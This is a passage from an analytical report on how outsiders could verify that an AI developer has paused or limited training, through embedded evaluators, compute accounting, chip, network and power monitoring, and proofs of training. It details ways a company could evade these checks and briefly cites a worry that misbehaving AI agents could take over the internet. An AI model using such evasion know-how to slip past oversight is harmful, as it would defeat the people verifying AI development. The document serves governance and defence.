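Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit these criteria neatly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the firm and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture may be too large to depend on one client's fees, but it also sells AI services to businesses, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers.

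METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

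METR has shown some independence since Gyges wrote, by publishing a disagreement with Anthropic that an evaluator that only wanted to please would probably have kept to itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But Anthropic had judged that those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, and METR found it plausible that they already had.

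Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a nuclear plant must admit its inspectors by law. An invited evaluator can expose a breach, and a company that suddenly withdrew its invitation would attract suspicion, but nothing obliges the company to keep giving the evaluator access.

#### Redactions

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly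 what is missing.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from Parliament.

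Byrne seems right about that distinction, though each new reader adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic's concern also has some merit. If its methods would speed up its rivals, publishing them would work against the slower pace it says it wants.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are evaluating, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would probably not give METR access otherwise. But this secrecy makes METR's silence about a pause very weak evidence, since METR may have checked the pause and be unable to say so, or may never have looked.

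Confirming a pause should require much less disclosure than explaining how fast research is going. METR could state which records it examined, when it examined them, and whether it found any pretraining of the next model before January. Anthropic has already published the schedule, so this would tell its rivals little. If METR's check had a 70% chance of detecting an early start, a reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance of one could lower that estimate to about 3% after a clean result.

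More companies may soon have someone who could make such a statement. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set. When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, it noted that there were also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

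## Accounting for a company's computing power

An evaluator who asks engineers about hidden work needs something to check their answers against. At a large AI developer, the best evidence is probably how the company used its chips. The evaluator can ask the company to account for all the computing those chips did, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Researchers call this compute accounting.

### From chips to a residual

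The verifier first counts the chips, using purchase records, rental bills and a walk through the data centre, then estimates what they could have done:

available computation = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so real software might get 40% of the advertised speed, and the formula counts only that useful part. The company then declares every job its chips ran and how much computation each one took. The residual is whatever those jobs leave unexplained:

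residual = available computation − declared computation

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days the chips could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the declared jobs account for 98% of that, about 6 × 10^24 operations are left unexplained, which is the work of 2,000 chips for the whole period.

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. A hidden run of that size would take about a third of this developer's capacity for 90 days, far more than the 2% residual, so the company could account for it only by describing it as something else.

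An auditor can look for such false descriptions by choosing chip-hours at random and examining the job running in each. If a third of the chip-hours belong to a misdescribed run, ten random picks have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the auditor has only an 80% chance of recognising the run each time a pick lands on it, the chance of detecting it is about 95%.

Some computing power may go unaccounted for even if the company has not cheated, because jobs crash, technicians replace broken chips, and engineers run short tests that nobody logs. The verifier should ask for an explanation, as arms inspectors do when a few kilograms of material are missing, and should investigate more closely if the same 2,000 chips go unexplained week after week.

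A wrong estimate of useful speed can cause larger errors than careless logging. If the developer's engineers got 10% more out of each chip than the verifier assumed, the accounts would miss another 3 × 10^25 operations, five times the residual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a workload's best achievable speed among the problems that still need research.

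A verifier can partly avoid this problem by counting hours instead of operations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its chip-hours that records the kind of work and the type of chip. The company would then publish the share that goes to research on making models more capable. In their example, this share is 66% at a company that is not slowing down and 20% at one that is. They argue that a determined company could beat their basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

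An error of 6% is small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%. It is less reassuring if the company has promised to stop some kind of work entirely, because 6% of the example developer's capacity is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Dean and Larsen must also define which research counts as making models more capable, and a company could dispute that definition much as IBM disputed "general purpose".

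Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that rules and voluntary schemes in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Experiments too small to notice

Scher's warning that banned research may need very little computing is based on a study by his colleague Peter Barnett. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments.

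About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit of roughly 10^21 operations, the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The example developer's residual is about 6,000 times that limit. Nine of the innovations took negligible computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run.

| Computation | Operations | Share of the example developer's 90 days |
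|---|---|---|
| Everything the chips could do | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10^26 | 32% |
| EU threshold for extra safety duties | 10^25 | 3% |
| Unexplained residual | 6 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Limit that would allow half of Barnett's innovations | about 10^21 | 0.0003% |
| Experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.00001% |

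Random checks do not help much at this scale. To have a 90% chance of finding an experiment that used 10^21 operations, the auditor would have to examine about 700,000 chip-hours. Compute accounting can therefore support a claim such as "we have not trained a larger model since June", but not "we have stopped research".

Barnett's figures are rough. They leave out failed experiments, which can use a lot of computation, and many of the papers did not test their ideas at full scale. But researchers who had to work within a limit would probably find experiments that need less computation. The study covers only pretraining and only openly published models, so the largest companies' secret methods may have taken more computation to develop.

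Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued until 2028, the median experiment would need around 10^24 operations, and the example developer's residual would have room for only about six of that size. Compute accounting may therefore become better at catching research, though many useful experiments would still need far less computation than the median.

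None of this would help with Larkfield. A face-matching model might take about 10^19 operations to train, which one of the example developer's chips could do in about seven hours. Larkfield could honestly account for 99.9% of its computing and still have enough left over to train the model again.

### Records from the chips and the network

The company writes the declaration, so a verifier wants evidence from instruments that the company does not control. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of such evidence: features built into the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as electricity. They would also draw on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

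Some chips can already block startup if the software is unapproved and produce an attestation of what they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any other method. But the verifier would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and companies might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

Counting operations on the chip itself would make the accounting much simpler. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But Nvidia meant them for debugging, and the chip's operator can access them through its software. A tamper-resistant meter could be small. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip and take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has shown a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18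 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have the feature.

Network taps could work with chips that companies already own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for one that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the company stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the company to send the corresponding data to a secure facility. A computer there checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work produces it. The verifier learns the result without reading the data.

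Each side can also check the other's equipment. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre between two paths, lets the company see exactly what the verifier receives. This design avoids the need for one instrument that both sides trust, which inspectors had to find when they measured plutonium in closed containers.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, regardless of total traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records. If the example developer sends out 2,000 terabytes in 90 days and two of them are the weights of an undeclared model, the weights make up 0.1% of the traffic, and the same number of checks would probably find them. If the weights were a hundredth of that size, the chance would fall to about 3%.

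The tap records what leaves the building, so it makes an undeclared model hard to take out but does not directly reveal the model's training. Somebody must also guard the building to make sure every cable passes through the tap and nobody walks out with a drive. The checking facility has problems too, because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice. Cost is not the main obstacle, since Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

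### Recognising training from outside

Training and inference load a chip in different ways, and software called a workload classifier can learn to tell them apart. Ansari describes classifiers that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They did this in cooperative settings, where nobody was trying to evade detection.

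Classifiers are less accurate when the operator disguises its workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reviews two earlier classifiers that were right 97% and 98% of the time on ordinary work. Their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% against some disguises that were not in their training data. An additional test in one of those studies brought detection back to at least 98%, but a verifier cannot count on having anticipated every disguise.

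The paper's alternative compares a chip's electrical current with recordings made during declared work. The paper reports a test on 23.4 hours of current data from one chip, using software that had been given no examples of training. On the test day, the software detected all 188 complete episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

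That result is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate the example developer's 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to monitor a sample of the chips, or act only when many raised the alarm together, as they should during a large training run. The test also used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

When the recording of honest work is incomplete, the monitor constantly raises false alarms, so the verifier at least knows there is a problem to fix. A contaminated recording is worse because the monitor can miss training without raising an alarm. The verifier can sometimes detect contamination by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm goes off. This test doesn't catch every contaminated recording, so the verifier also has to supervise how the company's chips are used while the probe is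 recording.

### What a power meter leaves open

A current probe can help to show what kind of work a chip is doing. To complete the accounts, the verifier also needs to know how much. Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter should put some limit on the total, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out how tight that limit is. Over any period, a chip's energy use is

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

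where the overhead is what the chip draws for everything except computing. The meter gives only the sum. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chip, one operation took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), even when the chip stored its numbers in the same format throughout. The same meter reading can therefore come from fewer expensive operations or from more cheap ones.

The paper uses the symbol β for the computation that this uncertainty leaves room for:

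β = largest hidden computation the power trace cannot exclude ÷ declared capacity

Declared capacity is the most work the machine could have done in the period using the declared number format. If β were zero, no hidden work could have taken place, and if it were 0.1, the reading could be consistent with hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity. Hidden work must also fit on the machine, so β is zero for a chip that the declared work keeps fully occupied, however uncertain its energy use.

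| What the verifier has | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| A power meter, and confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Also an assumption that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the AI work tested | 0.071 |
| Also an assumption that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

β can exceed one because declared capacity counts only operations in the declared format, and chips can do simpler arithmetic faster. A value of 1.16 means that the meter cannot rule out more hidden operations than the machine could have done in that format over the whole period. This upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. It takes every uncertain quantity at its most unfavourable value, whether or not all those values could occur together, and assumes that hidden operations take as few resources as operations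 that compute nothing useful.

The researchers also tested an adversarial schedule, a sequence of work chosen to defeat the meter. They compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one doing only the declared work and the other doing extra work too. In the most extreme pair, the extra work came to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for a meter with a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is poor.

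If the lower figure held for all of the example developer's chips, the meter would leave about 1.3 × 10^26 operations unaccounted for, too many to rule out a training run above the old US threshold. Even a β of 0.059 would leave about 1.8 × 10^25, three times the 2% residual. These amounts give only a sense of scale, because the study does not show that its results apply to a whole data centre, where many chips share power and cooling.

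The figure of 0.059 depends on conditions that verifiers cannot yet meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if they know the speed and voltage at which the company's chip ran; otherwise β stays close to one. No deployable method measures them, although an antenna beside the rack might. The calculation also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the company's. With chips from another maker, β after re-running might be 0.54 instead of 0.34. Hidden work might also use less energy than the two kinds of AI computation that the researchers measured.

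Power meters are therefore better as a supplement than as the main instrument, but they can help check simple claims. If a company says it has shut down a site and the meter shows the site drawing 50 megawatts, the verifier has reason to ask why.

### Undeclared sites and rented chips

All these instruments measure only computing the verifier already knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave hidden data centres out of their design, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for them as a separate task.

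Large computing sites are hard to hide but not always easy to identify. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would certainly notice that load, but could not tell from its size that it came from AI chips. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and this is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock.

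A site a tenth as large draws about one megawatt, and even more other buildings draw that much, including hospitals, cold stores and hotels. Over 90 days, 1,000 chips at the example developer's speed could do about 3 × 10^24 operations, half the residual. In the same time, 10,000 chips could do five times the residual, though that is still under a third of the old US threshold. These totals grow with time, so a verifier who checks only whether any site is large enough to finish a big run in three months would miss a smaller site that could finish it in a year.

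A company would probably find it harder to hide a computing site than a state would. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million before the building and electricity, and a listed company would have to explain that spending to its financial auditors. A verifier with access to the accounts could compare payments for chips, power and buildings with the sites the company has declared.

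A company leaves less for outsiders to find when it rents computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can get around some hardware checks by renting data centre capacity in another country. However, the cloud provider will normally have a record of the rental because it has to bill the customer. Ansari rates these billing records as usable now, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a company owns.

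*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their peak speed, how heavily the customer used them and for how long. The providers would report the totals twice a year to the US agency that enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors. They would probably also need to share information with one another. If four providers each truthfully reported that the same customer used 3 × 10^25 operations, only someone who added the reports together would see that the total had passed 10^26.

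A company that wants others to believe its renunciation could make its computing power easier to account for by letting its cloud providers send their records to the verifier. The verifier would still have to learn which providers the company uses, perhaps from its bank payments, and whether a subsidiary or contractor rents chips for it. If a company broke a pause as short as OpenAI's 11-day one in September, reports every six months would come too late to catch this while it was happening. They could still help expose it afterwards if they gave daily figures.

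### The dispute over feasibility

People who have studied these methods seem to disagree about whether they can work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that a pause would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. It describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The ingredients of a training run have many other uses, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

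Harack and colleagues sound much more hopeful and conclude that states could verify many AI agreements today. But most of the agreements they rate as verifiable now are about sharing knowledge, supplying chips or pooling resources. A pause requires rules on what data centres may compute, and they conclude that states can't verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include building special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted.

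Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check on each other, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve the remaining problems. They do not try to cover smaller projects.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Anthropic compares training runs with missile silos, which a rival can photograph from a satellite without permission. Harack and colleagues agree that one state can learn little about another's computing on its own, and their more hopeful conclusion depends on the other state letting verification equipment into its data centres. They also assume two things that would make verification harder, namely that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little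 loss, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computation needed.

The real differences are about time and political will. Anthropic points out that earlier arms control systems took decades to build and says there will not be that much time with AI, though it does not say that verification is impossible. Even five years looks slow given the predictions of its chief executive, Amodei. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. In November, he still called a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly for reasons unrelated to verification, such as the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

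Experts also disagree widely about how hard verification hardware would be to build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware that rival states could use, and they ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. More money and people would probably speed up work on network taps and sensors, but would do less to speed up the replacement of old chips with new ones, which takes years.

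Anthropic's pessimism about verification seems right for rival states today, but a company that has invited the verifier in is much easier to check. An embedded evaluator could compare the company's records of computing jobs with its chip purchases and cloud bills without any new hardware.

A company could also simplify the accounting by turning chips off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better instruments would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. For a short pause, a developer could disconnect a site's power while an inspector watched the meter, but it would lose the income from every customer the site serves.

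## Proving what was and was not trained

Compute accounting can show how much work a company's chips did, but the verifier still has to find out what each job was. Say Larkfield announces that it has replaced its face-matching software with a program that only counts visitors. It might claim that the counter's weights came from a particular training run, that the run used no photographs labelled with people's identities, and that Larkfield has trained no other relevant model since. These claims need different evidence, because even a perfect record of the counter's training would not rule out that Larkfield trained a face matcher the following week.

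*How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar distinction between auditing declared training runs, which catches false declarations after the fact, and monitoring chips, which is also needed to catch prohibited work as it runs. The audits have improved a lot, and some are now efficient enough to use on small language models.

### Replaying part of a run

A verifier with the data, code and starting weights could repeat a whole training run and compare the results, but this would take as much computation as the original. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning that takes less. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how it works. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the order of the data. The verifier confirms that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and repeats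 the training between them. If the result is close enough to the later checkpoint, that stretch passes. Repeating 20 stretches out of 1,000 takes 2% of the computation used in the original run.

Jia and colleagues designed their test to settle disputes over who owned a model, so they had in mind a thief who had the finished weights but had never trained them. Other researchers soon found ways to fake records that passed the test. A company with something to hide is harder to catch than a thief, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training run. Shavit leaves open the problem of finding a method that is both efficient and provably secure against such a company.

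Replay also has to allow for the small rounding differences between chips. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures these differences before the audit by running the same training on several kinds of chip and recording how far apart the gradients are. A gradient is the change that a batch of examples calls for in each weight. A replay fails if it differs by more than the chips alone would explain. The method caught every shortcut tested, such as skipping data or using less precise arithmetic. An attacker who knew the rule and kept every change within the permitted range could not steer the model's answers under this method, but beat the original proof-of-learning test even when the verifier had a checkpoint from every step.

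The audit added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurement of rounding differences. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps rather than at every step cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000. With fixed settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honestly reported stretches of training.

Su and colleagues designed this for a customer who hires another firm to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the data and the starting model, and either measures the rounding differences or has someone else do it. A committee with an honest majority runs the replays. Larkfield, however, chooses the data and is also the company under suspicion. If it measured the rounding differences itself, it could set the accepted range wide enough to hide cheating, so the auditor would have to measure them. Larkfield would also have to show the committee its data, because the method does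 not keep the data private in a dispute.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different approach in 2023, which looks for traces of the declared data in the checkpoints. A language model does slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint saved soon after a batch should do unusually well on that batch. This resembles membership inference, but the tester has checkpoints from during the run as well as the finished model. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the approach often misses added data, because the traces of the declared data remain when the trainer mixes in other data. This is a serious weakness in checking a renunciation, where the worry is usually that the company used data it did not declare.

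### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires either letting somebody see the data and weights or using a sealed computer that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both by convincing the verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that someone trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The company commits to the data by publishing a short code, much like a hash, that it cannot later match to different data.

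The company then rewrites the training as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. A common method called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm this without checking each equation. The company claims that a very long sum has a certain value, and in each round the verifier sends a random challenge that halves the number of terms left. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a company that lied about the total would almost certainly fail one of them.

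Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes a great deal of computation. AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs use exact arithmetic and must cover every intermediate result. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one step of training VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

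*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects more recent figures. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone, takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps on the largest of these models would keep one chip busy for about four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds a step for a system that also ties the run to a public starting model and a list of data sources. Proving may be fast enough for a short fine-tuning run that a regulator cares about, but it is far too slow for training a large model from scratch.

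A proof of training can also help auditors check what the company left out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company first proves that its committed model was trained on its committed data. Auditors can then request calculations on the committed data and model. For example, an auditor could ask Larkfield how many training images are labeled with a person's name or number and get a proven answer without seeing any images. A proven count of zero would not rule out images whose identity labels Larkfield had stored under another heading.

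Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model does on a test, which takes less computation than proving how it was trained. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test examples, so it can't tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Larkfield could use this method to prove that its visitor counter is no better than chance at telling whether two photographs show the same person, and it could not swap in a harmless model for the test. But the model might still do better after some fine-tuning, and the proof would not show what Larkfield had trained it on.

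#### A proposal for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. It proposes proving only random samples of the run. The company would commit to its training procedure, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results during the run. Devices on the network cables would independently record what the machines sent one another. The auditor would then pick numbers from the run at random, and the company would prove it had calculated them correctly.

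Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a first usable version is about 36 months away. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of each training step that calculates how to change the weights, for a network of even a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof. *zkDL* and the fine-tuning systems do prove backpropagation with simplified numbers, so Peigné and colleagues presumably mean a proof in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which leading developers rely on heavily.

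### Protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor can sign an attestation of which program ran there, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can trust the result without a mathematical proof. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses such hardware to certify differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the model.

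Training entirely in the protected area of an ordinary processor made it eight to nine times slower. Ge and colleagues therefore let unprotected AI chips do the heavy calculations while the protected processor keeps the official copy of the weights and recalculates a random sample of the results. This added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the running time on language models. Only the newest hardware, such as Nvidia's B200, offers full protection for both the ordinary processors and the AI chips, and the older A100 offers none.

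The protected processor also has to tolerate rounding differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide a small change inside that tolerance at every step. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences on the steps they check, so that many small changes in the same run add up to a failed check. Replay methods could also keep such a total.

### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma designed their system for scientific publishing, where readers lack the resources to retrain every model they read about. It combines low-overhead records of every step with occasional replays.

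1. Before and after each update, the system makes a fingerprint of the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the result. Changing just a few weights always changes the fingerprint. If it takes 10 measurements of a row of 1,000 weights, for example, a change that none of the measurements picks up must alter at least 11 weights in that row. The system also hashes the optimiser state, the running figures that the training program keeps alongside the weights.
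2. It hashes the batch of data, then separately hashes every overlapping stretch of text of a fixed length within the batch.
3. It adds the record to a chain. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that works only once, so the trainer can't go back and rewrite an earlier step. The weights at the end of one step must also be the weights at the start of the next.
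4. Only after it has recorded a step does the system make a random draw to decide whether to replay that step. In the main tests it replayed 1% of steps, on the trainer's own machines, and compared the results with what the trainer had recorded.
5. The verifier reads the chain and confirms the signatures, the links between steps, the random draws and the results of the replays. It also confirms that the fingerprint of the model it has been given appears in the chain.

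Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead was lowest when the chips spent much of their time waiting for one another, because the system could do its copying then. These are good results, but the tests used two chips at a time, and the model that Peigné and colleagues have in mind is 200 times larger.

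| Source of the figures | What the verifier gets | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Replays of random stretches on different chips | 14.3% more computation, plus the initial measurements | Qwen3, a language model |
| Xia and colleagues | A zero-knowledge proof of each fine-tuning step | About 1,000 times the step itself | Models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Liang and colleagues | A zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 131 seconds for the main operations | A model of 13 billion weights |
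| Ge and colleagues | Random recalculation on a protected processor | 4.4% to 14.9% more time | Language models |
| Liu and Sharma | A record of every step and replays of 1% | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Models of up to 2 billion weights |
| Peigné and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proofs of random samples | 2% to 10%, estimated | Not built |

#### Asking what a run left out

A verifier can use the hashes of short stretches to check whether a run used a particular text, by hashing the text in the same way and searching the chain for a match. If the hash is absent and the records are true, no batch contained that text. Liu and Sharma call this an exclusion query. It goes further than the 2023 tests, which could find signs that a model was trained on something but could not show that it was trained on nothing else.

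Such proof requires considerable access. Liu and Sharma claim protection against a trainer who falsely says it left something out of training, but only if the verifier can see both the model and the training data. If the verifier has just the finished weights, they claim protection only against a trainer who adds undeclared data.

A hash also finds only exact copies. If Larkfield resized a photograph or changed one pixel, the hash would change. An auditor with a list of forbidden photographs could miss altered copies, and no list could cover every face. To confirm that a run used no labelled faces, an auditor would have to search the data, by hand or with a program. The chain would help show that this was the data Larkfield used.

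#### What the verifier has to trust

The replays happen on machines that the trainer controls, so a verifier has to trust the program that does the checking. The security argument assumes that this program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that it ran correctly. To make the system faster, Liu and Sharma built a version that relies on an obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that the trainer can't extract its secret keys. They assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. Skilled attackers have broken other programs of this kind, and a company that trains AI models employs plenty of skilled programmers. This low-overhead version is therefore more convincing as protection against a careless or mildly dishonest researcher than against a large company with a strong motive to cheat.

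The verifier also needs the starting weights, because the records cover only what happened after the first step. Liu and Sharma's guarantee excludes attacks through the starting weights so that people can use the system for fine-tuning.

### What a random sample misses

If outsiders replay a random 1% of training steps, and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance that a run with k false steps escapes detection is 0.99^k. With 500 false steps, that chance is about 0.7%, so a company that secretly trained on forbidden data for 500 steps would almost certainly be caught. With only 10 false steps, the chance of escape is about 90%.

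Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo the best unlearning methods they tested. The system would miss 16 false steps about 85% of the time, so a company could train a model honestly for months, restore a forbidden ability in a few minutes, and probably pass. To have a 95% chance of catching 10 false steps, the system would have to replay about 26% of all steps, which would remove most of its cost advantage.

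These figures assume that every replay of a false step exposes it, but Liu and Sharma can't guarantee this. A replay compares the fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one weight chosen at random. A change that left the fingerprint and the optimiser state intact would go undetected unless the replay happened to pick an altered weight, which could be very unlikely in a model with 2 billion weights. In tests on a 100-million-weight model, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that the fingerprint would miss, and it detected every one they report. That is reassuring, though a well-funded company could search for longer.

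Penalties can partly compensate for a low chance of detection. Su and colleagues have the trainer put down a deposit, which it loses if any replayed stretch fails. If cheating is worth $1 million to a company and the chance of detection is 10%, a deposit of more than $9 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. A verifier can also replay every step of the short fine-tuning runs that usually follow the main one, since repeating a few hundred steps takes little compute. Neither measure helps if the company copies the finished model to another computer and does the last 16 steps there, because those steps would not be in the chain.

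### Ruling out another run

Publishing the records of every declared run would not prove that a company had no others, as Shavit points out. But a verifier can use them as part of a longer argument, which needs three premises:

1. The verifier has a complete inventory of the chips the company could have used.
2. The company's records of its declared jobs are true, including how much computation each one took.
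3. Those jobs account for nearly everything the chips could have done.

If all three premises hold, a hidden run cannot be larger than the residual. For the developer with 100,000 chips, which left 6 × 10^24 operations unexplained over 90 days, this would rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations in that period. That would be good evidence that the developer had not secretly trained its next large model.

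#### Are the records true?

A chain like the one in Training Witnesses shows how a model's weights changed, but does not by itself show how many chips were used. A developer could train a model on 5,000 chips, declare 10,000, and use the other 5,000 for something else. The verifier therefore has to connect each record to particular chips at particular times.

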